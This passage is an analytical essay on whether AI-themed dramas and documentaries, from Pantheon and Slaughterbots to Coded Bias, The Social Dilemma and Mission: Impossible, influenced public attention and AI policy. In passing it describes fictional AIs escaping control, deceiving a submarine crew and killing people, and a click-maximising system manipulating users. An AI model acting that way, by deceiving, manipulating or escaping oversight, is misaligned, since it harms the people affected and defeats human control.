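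### Pantheon's cancellation and second life

Like *Transcendence*, the animated drama *Pantheon* is about scanning a person's brain to create a copy of their mind that runs on a computer. Craig Silverstein developed the series from short stories by Ken Liu, a former Microsoft engineer. Maddie, a teenager, starts getting messages from her dead father, whose employer has secretly kept an uploaded copy of him.

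The company, Logorhythms, runs only the analytical parts of its uploads' minds and regularly erases their memories to keep them working. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, it is also raising a clone of its founder, with actors playing his parents, hoping he will fix a flaw that eventually kills every upload. Governments then enter an arms race to make their own uploads.

The dangers in Pantheon's first season come mostly from companies and states. Silverstein told Freethink that he preferred stories about living with uploaded people to the familiar one in which an AI becomes self-aware and wipes everyone out, but the second season includes a version of that plot. The US government adds AI to Safe Surf, a program for destroying uploads, although a researcher worries that this will make it harder to control. Two decades later, Safe Surf gains free will and starts killing people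 around the world, until one of the main characters inspires it to leave for space.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | AMC orders two seasons |
| September–October 2022 | The first season appears on AMC+, AMC's streaming service |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 8 January 2023 | AMC cancels *Pantheon* and removes it from AMC+ |
| October 2023 | Amazon releases the second season in Australia and New Zealand |
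| November 2024 | Netflix adds the first season |
| February 2025 | Netflix adds the second season |
| 3 August 2025 | Altman praises the series |

AMC cancelled *Pantheon*, a well-reviewed drama about digital minds, less than six weeks after ChatGPT came out, despite the rush of interest in AI. Freethink attributes the decision to falling advertising revenue and the tax write-off AMC could claim by not showing the completed second season.

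Netflix has far more subscribers than AMC+, so the move to Netflix alone could explain why more people found the series later. Tom's Guide's *I came for the mind-bending sci-fi in this animated thriller on Netflix* still describes it as a show most people have never heard of. Freethink reports a growing cult following but cites admiring comments rather than viewing figures. The Observer's *Pantheon* (2025), a review in the University of Notre Dame's student newspaper, is typical. Its writer came across the series the month after it reached Netflix and thought it one of the most impactful of the year.

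The best-documented recommendation from an AI executive is Altman's post that *Pantheon*, a drama about companies exploiting digital minds, was "such a good show!", reported in Geekflare's *Sam Altman Is Already Using GPT-5, Launch Seems Imminent*. A user asked whether GPT-5, OpenAI's next model, had recommended it. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman just teased GPT-5 with one question* (2025) reports that he answered "turns out yes" with a screenshot in which he had asked for the most thought-provoking show about AI. Both sites, like Digital Watch's *Altman shares first glimpse of GPT-5 via Pantheon screenshot*, treated the exchange as news about the model, so the show became part of GPT-5's publicity.

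*Sam Altman loves this TV show*, a hostile commentary in TheBlaze, suggests that Altman liked *Pantheon* because it explores corporate wickedness and then lets everything turn out well. The series roughly fits that description, since its second season is much more hopeful about uploading than the first. Silverstein calls himself a "techno-realist" and hoped that viewers would see technology as something people can take responsibility for. Altman's post shows that he enjoyed the series, but not that it made him or anyone else more cautious.

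### How series differ from films

Viewers can watch a series without following its AI story, whereas anyone who watches all of *Ex Machina* sees Ava escape. A series' long running time therefore matters less than it seems. According to Semafor, Nolan built *Person of Interest* around a self-contained crime each week and only sometimes advanced the larger plot. In a blog post titled *Person of Interest*, one early viewer complains that the first episodes reduced the Machine to a "fortune-cookie dispenser". This viewer gave up after a month, about two years before Samaritan appeared.

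Even 74 hours of a series over five years is a small part of what a person watches, so cultivation theory may give little reason to expect more influence from a series than from a film. Comments from two of the cast hint at what closer exposure can do. Sarah Shahi told Maass that the series had made her more aware of surveillance, and Amy Acker said she now hesitated over location requests on her phone. Both were promoting the series and had spent far more time on it than any viewer.

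A series gives journalists several occasions for coverage, while a film usually gives them one. Maass's interview appeared on the day the fourth season began, and io9 ran others after the third-season finale and midway through the fourth. But publicity spread over years is less likely to produce a sharp peak in attention. Writers of a series can also change the story in response to events, which makes it harder to tell whether the series led public attention or followed it.

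Two dramas from 2020 are a rough test of how much attention an AI series can draw to AI risk when the news is about something else. *Devs*, which Alex Garland made for Hulu, began in March and is about a technology company whose secret quantum computer can reconstruct the past and predict the future. *Next*, which Fox broadcast from October to December, follows an inventor and an FBI agent trying to stop an AI that has escaped its makers' control.

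Neither series appears to have increased attention to AI risk. In the German coverage that Kieslich and colleagues studied, the number of stories about AI fell during the pandemic and stayed low until after both series had ended. This is weak evidence, because both series were American and the pandemic would have crowded out almost any other subject. Even so, Fox cancelled *Next*, a drama centred on loss-of-control risk that aired on a national broadcast network, before its first season had finished.

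## Slaughterbots and Do You Trust This Computer?

*Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute drama from November 2017, and *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary from April 2018, were made to warn people, whereas *Ex Machina* and *Person of Interest* were made mainly to entertain. *Slaughterbots* called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and Stuart Russell presented it at a United Nations meeting on those weapons. The documentary warned about AI in general and made no particular demand.

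### A film to replace Skynet

Russell had been involved in the subject since February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him asking him to support a new campaign against killer robots. Russell (2022) recalls that the email raised the possibility of a robot mistakenly targeting children playing with toy guns. By 2017 he thought researchers were failing to explain the danger to the public, the media or officials.

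In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell said a very senior American defence official had assured him that the department's experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. But Russell was worried about huge numbers of weapons that would obey orders. His story is a rare first-hand account of the *Terminator* films confusing a policy discussion, although he was a campaigner and did not name the official.

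Russell wrote a one-page outline for a short video, but little of the outline survived. A production company developed the script, and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute paid for the film. The title, "Slaughterbots", was one of 10 or 15 names they considered for the weapons. They needed a new word because American officials objected to "drones". The officials use that word for aircraft with human pilots on the ground, and they did not want a treaty to cover those aircraft.

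*Slaughterbots* opens with a product launch. The chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. It dodges his hand, then blows a hole in a mannequin's head. He says that nothing can stop a swarm of them. The film cuts to news reports of unknown attackers using the drones to kill politicians in the US Capitol and students at universities. Russell then appears as himself and says that the film shows the result of combining and shrinking "technologies that we already have", as Common Dreams (2017) reported.

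### The audience and the campaign

*AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) reports that Russell presented the film in Geneva at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Diplomats were there for talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks gave journalists a timely reason to cover the film, but the film did not cause the talks, which governments had agreed to in December 2016.

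*Slaughterbots* spread quickly online. In early December, Crowder reported hundreds of thousands of YouTube views, and on 22 December CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) put the total at more than 2 million, with dozens of news stories. Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) claimed over 70 million views. That figure comes from the organisation that funded the film, whereas the 2 million figure came from a critic with no reason to inflate it. Neither figure shows how many people finished the film or agreed with it.

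*Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, credits *Slaughterbots* with a vast amount of media coverage and discussions at major think tanks. The centre did not claim that the film affected policy.

### Scharre's four premises

Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, criticized *Slaughterbots* in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. He had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre thought the film worked very well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. He complained that its slick production immersed viewers and hid its leaps of logic. The immersion he described is close to what psychologists call narrative transportation, and he was in effect accusing the film of presenting fiction as evidence.

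Scharre accepted that engineers could build such a drone, but he called four other assumptions in the film "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes all four in full. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues answered Scharre in January 2018 in the magazine that had published his article. Russell had explained his position on most of these points to Crowder 17 days before that article appeared.

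Russell argued that tiny, mass-produced drones could become weapons of mass destruction even if no government intended it. He compared autonomous weapons to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software does the work. Once software makes the decision to kill, the number of deaths depends on how many drones somebody buys. An army that bought a huge swarm for ordinary battles would therefore own a weapon of mass destruction. Russell guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce the drones shown in *Slaughterbots* in less than two years.

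Scharre and Russell disagreed about whether there was an effective defence against small drones. Scharre called the idea that there was none a farce. The American government was working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in *Slaughterbots*. Russell knew of no defence that worked against a large swarm. He argued that a naval laser could hit only one drone at a time, that engineers could protect drones against electromagnetic pulses, and that defensive swarms would have to be waiting wherever an attack might come.

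A later attack supports part of each man's case. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones under the false roofs of truck trailers and used them to damage or destroy dozens of Russian military aircraft, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* recounts. The article recommends jamming, physical barriers and drones that attack other drones. Defences exist, as Scharre said, but they are of little use unless they are in place before an attack.

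**Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists.** Scharre distinguished these from cruder weapons, which he thought nobody could keep from terrorists because hobby drone technology was already too widespread. If so, a ban would do little to prevent small attacks. Russell replied to a similar objection by citing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the treaty stops countries from mass-producing them, and chemical companies have to check who places large orders. He added that a group with a few dozen drones might as well pilot them by hand, that only an attacker with tens of thousands would need autonomy, and that a treaty could keep that many off the market.

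An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, complicates both men's arguments. It describes how someone could build slightly larger armed drones in a garage with a consumer 3D printer and parts from Amazon. Terrorists would then not need to steal drones from an army, and a treaty aimed at large manufacturers would miss many small ones.

**Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.** In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (February 2018), Scharre gave two recent examples. Attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected bigger attacks and eventually swarms, but thought such groups were unlikely to reach a scale that deserved to be called "weapons of mass destruction". War on the Rocks, a site for defence specialists, cited a report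 from the same month that predicted terrorists would use swarms in rapid, coordinated attacks. Russell was still discussing the question in 2021, on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*.

Scharre called the reply to his article thorough. According to an extract published by CNAS (2018), he thought the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would respond. Much of the film is therefore about technical feasibility, which Scharre already accepted. It shows the drone in detail but includes little about why armies would buy millions of these drones or how a treaty would stop the sales.

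Viewers could also accept the danger but reject the ban. Robert J. Marks, the engineering professor who wrote the Mind Matters article, called the film "Black Mirror-flavored" and agreed that the technology to build slaughterbots existed. He concluded that countries should keep developing military AI to counter them.

### What the delegates did

The diplomats who met in Geneva in November 2017 agreed to keep talking. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, supported a ban. France and Germany proposed a political declaration on human control over lethal attacks, but Russell thought the proposal gained little momentum. He called the agreement to continue a small victory, since the talks needed consensus and some people had feared that a country such as Russia would block them. When Crowder asked about a treaty, Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at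 less than 50/50.

The institute released a sequel with the same message, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before the convention's Sixth Review Conference. It had no more visible effect on the outcome than the first film. The conference also ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty, and the United States called that year for a non-binding code of conduct instead.

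The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Reuters, 2026).

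The convention's 128 members compromised because any one of them can block a decision. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, as the conference's president explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026. The new talks are due to run into 2028, after Russell's ten years end.

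In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark called the agreement empty and urged governments to take the issue to an assembly where the majority would be heard. He probably meant the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. He also said slaughterbots were already killing civilians. The Associated Press was more cautious, citing activists who said armed drones that can choose their own targets had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widely used.

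Nobody involved in the 2026 talks appears to have credited the film with the support for binding rules. The Reuters, Associated Press and AFP reports do not mention it, and use the campaign's older term, "killer robots", for the weapons. The word "slaughterbots" now appears mainly in statements by the organisation that paid for the film. Diplomats have used other comparisons, such as the "Oppenheimer moment" that Austria's foreign minister spoke of in 2024. Wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East have also given governments a much stronger reason to worry about armed drones than any film could.

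### Musk's free weekend

Elon Musk was one of the speakers in Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* and paid to let anyone stream it free from its release on 5 April 2018 until the end of that weekend. Paine had earlier directed *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006) and a sequel in which Musk appeared.

The documentary argues that people are handing more decisions to machines they don't understand. It covers medicine, job losses, the manipulation of voters and autonomous weapons before turning to machines more intelligent than people. Many of its speakers had already taken part in the debates of 2014 and 2015, including Russell, Tegmark, Ray Kurzweil and Eric Horvitz. Jonathan Nolan, the creator of *Person of Interest*, also speaks in the film.

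Musk has the most alarming lines. He says a human dictator eventually dies, whereas an AI could become an "immortal dictator". He also compares humanity to an anthill that road builders destroy because it is in their path, though they don't hate ants. This comparison explains loss-of-control risk more clearly than his 2014 remark about *The Terminator*, because it does not require a hostile machine.

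The film's effect on public attention would be hard to separate from that of other news. In March, reporters had revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Google employees were protesting against their company's work on military drone footage. On the Tuesday after the free weekend, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the Senate. A rise in searches about AI that week could have come from any of these events. Musk's fame also makes the film's effect harder to isolate, since his warnings had made headlines for years without a documentary.

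The UN talks on autonomous weapons resumed in Geneva on 9 April, the day after the free streaming ended. Paine's film covered these weapons and had a very famous sponsor, but it included no call for viewers to press their governments for a ban, so a worried viewer had no obvious next step. *Slaughterbots* was much shorter, and its makers launched it at talks that could lead to a ban. Its only message was that machines should not be allowed to choose to kill people, so its viewers could at least tell a government what to outlaw.

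That focus also makes *Slaughterbots* easier to judge. Its makers wanted a ban, and nine years later there isn't one. The most likely reason is the convention's consensus rule, which lets a few governments block a treaty whatever the public thinks. *Do You Trust This Computer?* had no goal beyond raising concern, so it can't fail in the same way, but there is also little basis for saying it succeeded.

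*iHuman* (2019), a documentary by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, was similarly broad, covering surveillance, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Schei had filmed Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, long before most people had heard of him. In early November 2023, the Guardian released a short film made from her footage. About two weeks later, Sutskever and the rest of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which briefly made Sutskever one of the most talked-about scientists in the world.

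## Coded Bias and The Social Dilemma

*Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma* both premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020 and deal mainly with present-day harms. *Coded Bias* is about biased software, especially face recognition, and *The Social Dilemma* is about social media feeds designed to keep people scrolling. Politicians were acting on face recognition before *Coded Bias* came out, so the film deserves little credit for the limits that followed in 2020. *The Social Dilemma* reached far more people and drew a public reply from Facebook, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on viewers.

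### The experiment behind Coded Bias

Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* follows Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab who had noticed that face-tracking software did not reliably detect her until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined whether commercial products had similar faults. It tested three products that guess whether a face is male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

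Buolamwini and her co-author, Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research, needed new photographs because about 80% of the people in one test set and 86% in another had lighter skin. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which had many women in parliament and populations with very different skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". The table shows how often each product got a person's sex wrong.

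| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have truthfully advertised its product as 94% accurate. But darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product tested.

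The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and showed the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women, so photo quality was not the main cause. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour was the only cause, since the companies' training data might also have lacked certain face shapes or hairstyles.

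*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex, not face recognition, which matches a face to a name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, produced better evidence on face recognition in December 2019. It found that the technology misidentified African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, according to a broadcast from Sundance published by Truthout as *Facial Recognition Technology and AI Are Tainted With Racial Bias*.

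### The hearing in the film

On 22 May 2019, Buolamwini testified before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform at a hearing on face recognition and civil rights. VentureBeat's *Facial recognition moratorium receives bipartisan support in Congress* reports that both parties wanted limits on police use of the technology. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, said it was "time for a timeout". His colleague Mark Meadows told the Democratic chairman that the subject had "hit the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together". Members promised a bill, but none passed during that Congress.

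The hearing took place eight months before the premiere of *Coded Bias* and is one of its main scenes. Kantayya said in TNW's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya data rights are civil rights* that she didn't know she had a film until Buolamwini testified, because the testimony gave the story its "character arc". Political attention therefore came before the film and helped to make it.

### The pauses of June 2020

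| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru publish *Gender Shades* |
| 14 May 2019 | San Francisco bans its police and other city agencies from using face recognition |
| 22 May 2019 | Buolamwini testifies to the House committee |
| January 2020 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, passes a ban; *Coded Bias* premieres at Sundance |
| 25 May 2020 | A police officer murders George Floyd in Minneapolis |
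| 8 June 2020 | IBM says it will stop selling general-purpose face recognition |
| 10 June 2020 | Amazon stops police use of its face recognition for a year |
| 11 June 2020 | Microsoft says it will not sell face recognition to American police until there is a federal law |
| 24 June 2020 | Boston passes a ban |
| 9 September 2020 | Portland, Oregon, passes a ban that also covers private businesses |
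| November 2020 | *Coded Bias* opens in a few cinemas and online |
| 5 April 2021 | *Coded Bias* comes to Netflix |

The protests after Floyd's murder explain why the companies acted when they did. IBM and Microsoft had known about the errors in their products for more than two years, yet they and Amazon all announced their decisions within 17 days of the murder. IBM's chief executive announced its decision in a letter to members of Congress about police reform that named Floyd. The later two announcements were probably also responses to the first, since they followed it so closely.

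The research helps to explain why the companies gave up face recognition in particular. Few of the protesters' many complaints about the police concerned software, but researchers and campaigners had already made face recognition a known example of racial bias, so a technology company that wanted to respond had an obvious product to withdraw. The research had also changed the products. In 2019, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who also appears in *Coded Bias*, found that all three companies from the first test had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon's product, which was not in the first test, misclassified about 31% of them.

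*Coded Bias* can have had very little influence on the June 2020 pauses, because only festival audiences had seen it by then. Its limited release that November, during the pandemic, grossed $10,236. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely about six weeks after the film reached Netflix, but the timing is weak evidence of the film's influence, because the original one-year pause was about to expire and Amazon had to announce something that spring anyway.

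### Screenings for campaigners

The film was more useful to people who were already campaigning. Its *Activist Toolkit* (2020) has chapters on tactics and organisations to join, and a "declaration of data rights". In an opening letter, Kantayya writes that she can hear protesters outside her window in Brooklyn. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded in 2016, presents the film as the story of its push for the first American law limiting face recognition. In *Spotlight Documentary Coded Bias*, it asks readers to share its policy work or donate.

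The League of Women Voters invited panellists from the American Civil Liberties Union and Stop LAPD Spying to a local screening of *Coded Bias*. Skolnik, in *Film Screening of Coded Bias*, reports that several of them opposed face recognition however accurate it became, because people cannot opt out of being watched. The findings of *Gender Shades* cannot support this broader objection, since a company could respond to them by fixing the errors, and a more accurate product might make surveillance worse.

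In 2025, five years after the release of *Coded Bias*, the Algorithmic Justice League and the University of Oxford organised screenings around the world, according to MIT Media Lab's *Coded Bias 5th Anniversary Virtual Finale Event*. However, audiences for discussions of AI ethics probably include many people who were already concerned.

### The Social Dilemma and its audience

Jeff Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix released on 9 September 2020, argues that social media companies use AI to predict and influence what users do, so that users see more advertisements. Former employees of Google, Facebook and Twitter explain how this works. The most prominent is Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group.

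Actors play out the argument in scenes between the interviews. A teenager called Ben promises to stay off his phone for a week. Three AIs, all played by the same actor, watch him from a control room and notice that he has stopped using it. They send him a notification that his ex-girlfriend is seeing someone else, and he picks up the phone. They then show him political videos until he joins an extremist rally, where the police detain him.

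Netflix said that 38 million households, about a fifth of its subscribers, watched *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days. The Independent's *American Murder, Enola Holmes, and more* ranks it as the service's second most-watched documentary up to then, behind one about a murdered family, which drew 52 million households. But Fortune (2021) reports that Netflix counted an account after two minutes of viewing. Until the start of 2020, the company had required 70% of a film, according to The Streamable's *‘Enola Holmes’, ‘The Old Guard’, and ‘Project Power’ Saw 75+ Million Viewers*. The number of households that finished *The Social Dilemma* must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller. In *Awareness in Action*, the Center for Humane Technology puts the audience at more than 100 million by 2025, but the film made the organisation famous, so it has a strong incentive to choose a generous figure.

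No study appears to have surveyed viewers before and after they watched, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Digital Tattoo, a University of British Columbia project, says many people announced on Twitter that they would delete their social media accounts, then found it hard to give up such a routine part of their lives. Facebook's reported daily users rose from 1.82 billion in September 2020 to 1.84 billion in December. These worldwide totals are too crude to rule out an effect on people who saw the film, especially since the pandemic was keeping many people at home.

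### Facebook's rebuttal and the Senate

In early October Facebook published a seven-point reply, which is good evidence that the film worried the company. Facebook's *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020) accuses the film of burying the substance "in sensationalism" and of relying on people who had left the industry years before. It says that the teams building the News Feed had no incentive to increase the time people spent on it, and cites as proof a 2018 change that cut use of Facebook by 50 million hours a day. It also notes that Netflix uses an algorithm to decide which subscribers should see *The Social Dilemma*, which is a fair point about how the film found such a large audience but doesn't refute it.

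On 17 November 2020, Senator Lindsey Graham asked Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Jack Dorsey of Twitter whether they had seen *The Social Dilemma*. Zuckerberg said he was "familiar with it" and Dorsey said no. Graham encouraged both to watch it and compared social media to tobacco, which people had also once thought harmless (Rev, *Mark Zuckerberg & Jack Dorsey Testimony Transcript Senate Tech Hearing November 17*, 2020).

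The film may have influenced what Graham talked about at the hearing, but it did not cause the hearing. His committee had summoned the two men mainly because Twitter had blocked a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son, and senators wanted to change the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what users post. Graham's opening statement described a "slot machine effect" in apps, a comparison that Harris makes in the film. However, Harris had been making it for years, and Graham also cited several studies of teenagers.

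Just before the question about the film, Zuckerberg told Graham that Facebook did not want its products to be addictive. Senators were still citing that answer in 2026. In *Blackburn Lays Bare Zuckerberg’s ‘Litany of Lies’ to the American People*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office contrasts it with a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg listed a 12% increase in time spent among the company's goals. The email also weakens Facebook's rebuttal, although the company could reply that it changed course in 2018.

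By 2026 Congress had stronger material than a documentary. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research in 2021. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA* has the transcript of a hearing about court verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico. Blackburn said the verdicts proved that social media companies had intentionally designed their platforms to cause harm. *The Social Dilemma* made similar accusations earlier and to a very large audience, but the documents and verdicts would have been news without it.

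### What critics disliked

Some of the strongest criticism of *The Social Dilemma* came from people who shared its concerns. In Slate, Pranav Malhotra complained that it ignored scholars who had criticised technology companies for years, such as Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and Siva Vaidhyanathan, and that it repeated a familiar story in which technology alone causes the harm. Two employees of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, welcomed the film's popularity but wanted more diverse voices. Noble does appear in *Coded Bias*, where most of the experts are women and many are Black.

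The omission affects the film's argument as well as who gets credit. Former insiders naturally present the problem as one of product design, which better designers could fix. Noble's research concerned racism in search results, and a film that started from her work would have addressed who is harmed most. A reviewer for The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, who had advised the American network CBS, made a related complaint that the film had chosen attractive technologists with unsupported opinions over long-winded professors.

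Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma Is a Half Missed Opportunity* responds to the criticism that the film contained nothing new by arguing that many heavy users of social media don't know an algorithm chooses the posts they see. But it objects to the scenes in which three scheming men represent the algorithms, because they insert fictional evidence into a documentary. A recommendation system ranks posts by how likely a user is to respond to them, and the companies often predict this badly. The men in the control room, by contrast, understand Ben, discuss his weaknesses and nearly always succeed. Viewers could easily conclude that the technology is far more powerful than the interviews establish.

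John Naughton defended the drama in The Guardian because he thought people constantly distracted by their phones need to see what is being done to them. That is a reasonable case for dramatising the system, but not for portraying it as so competent.

### From social media to extinction

People who worry about human extinction might see these films as competition for limited public attention, because both focus on harms already happening. In *The Social Dilemma*, Harris argues that people have been watching for the moment when technology overtakes human strengths and have missed the earlier moment when it overwhelms human weaknesses, which he calls "checkmate on humanity".

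The film could also have prepared viewers to take loss-of-control risk seriously. The Sundance Institute advertised *The Social Dilemma* as the story of a "powerful, hidden artificial intelligence" leading civilisation towards self-destruction, and compared it to *The Matrix*. Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* offers a more serious connection, using social media algorithms as an example of machines pursuing a badly chosen goal. A system told to maximise clicks may learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, even if nobody at the company wanted that. The film's interviews can help viewers understand this idea, but its three scheming men obscure it, much as the *Terminator* android obscures Skynet.

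Harris's later career supports the idea that *The Social Dilemma* prepared the public for warnings about AI. In March 2023 he and Aza Raskin, who also appears in the film, gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma", after the film's title. They described social media as humanity's first encounter with AI, which humanity had lost, and the new chatbots as the second. They opened by claiming that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI at 10% or more, a figure from a survey question that fewer than 200 people had answered. Harris then signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he later appeared in *The AI Doc*.

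*The Social Dilemma* probably helped Harris get a hearing, since he is not an AI researcher. According to the Center for Humane Technology, the film's publicity put the group's staff and ideas on programmes such as *The Daily Show* and *The Joe Rogan Experience*. But ChatGPT had come out a little over three months before the talk, and by then almost anyone with a warning about AI could find an audience. Harris is also only one campaigner, and his example doesn't show whether the film's viewers changed their minds as he did.

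Gebru, who appears in *Coded Bias*, and three co-authors argued that the open letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the people whom existing systems were already harming. An experiment has since found little evidence that talk of extinction distracts the public from such harms, but it did not test whether films about those harms distract the public from the risk of extinction. President Biden sought views on both concerns in June 2023, when he invited Harris and Buolamwini to the same meeting about AI in San Francisco.

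## Mission: Impossible and President Biden's order on AI

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Within two days, several news and entertainment sites reported that a Tom Cruise film, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, had helped inspire it. This is the best-known claim that a film influenced AI policy. It rests on one sentence from a White House aide, who did not say there that the film had influenced the order.

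### The Entity

*Dead Reckoning* opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. It begins aboard the Sevastopol, a Russian stealth submarine with an AI defence system. The AI, later known as the Entity, tricks the crew into sinking their own submarine with a torpedo. Everyone on board dies, and the Entity disappears into the world's computer networks. Governments then compete for a key that would let its owner destroy or control the Entity. Cruise's character, Ethan Hunt, sets out to destroy it. Late in the film, the US director of national intelligence reveals that the Entity began as a cyber weapon for sabotaging the submarine.

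The Entity is a clear example of loss-of-control risk, but the film also uses it to show a present-day harm. In Venice, it imitates a colleague's voice over Hunt's radio and leads him into a fight. *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning*, a review in The Conversation, emphasizes the threat to truth and describes AI as a timely villain.

The film's timing was partly accidental. The film-makers devised the Entity during the pandemic and finished the main filming in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so they were not responding to the chatbot. They had first planned to release the film in July 2021, more than two years before Biden signed his order on AI.

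### What Bruce Reed said

Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported for the Associated Press on the morning of the signing that Biden had relaxed one weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat, by watching *Dead Reckoning*. They wrote that AI had seemed inescapable for him, but they did not say which weekend he watched the film. Most of their article is about the order and the months of meetings that led to it.

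Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched the film with Biden. If the president "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI before that movie", Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

Reed's remark could be a serious observation or a light comment about the president's weekend, and it leaves open whether the film changed anything Biden did. Reed was well placed to claim more, because Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put him in charge of developing their AI strategy, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) shows that he later convened the council of officials that carried out the order.

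Reed said more about real AI than about the film. He told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that can turn three seconds of a person's voice into an invented conversation. Boak and O'Brien reported that the danger of such fakes led Biden to make labelling AI-generated material a priority. They did not link the film to this or any other specific part of the order.

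Biden also talked about deepfakes at the signing. He described watching one of himself and asking, "When the hell did I say that?" (Kilander, 2023, *Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night*, The Independent). He does not appear to have commented publicly on the film.

### How the claim grew

On the day of the signing, The Western Journal's *Is Biden's Monday Executive Order Influenced by Something He Saw in Newest 'Mission Impossible' Movie?* asked whether the film had influenced the order. The next evening, the entertainment site ComicBook.com stated it as fact, writing in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* (2023) that Biden "was inspired to issue such an order" after watching the film.

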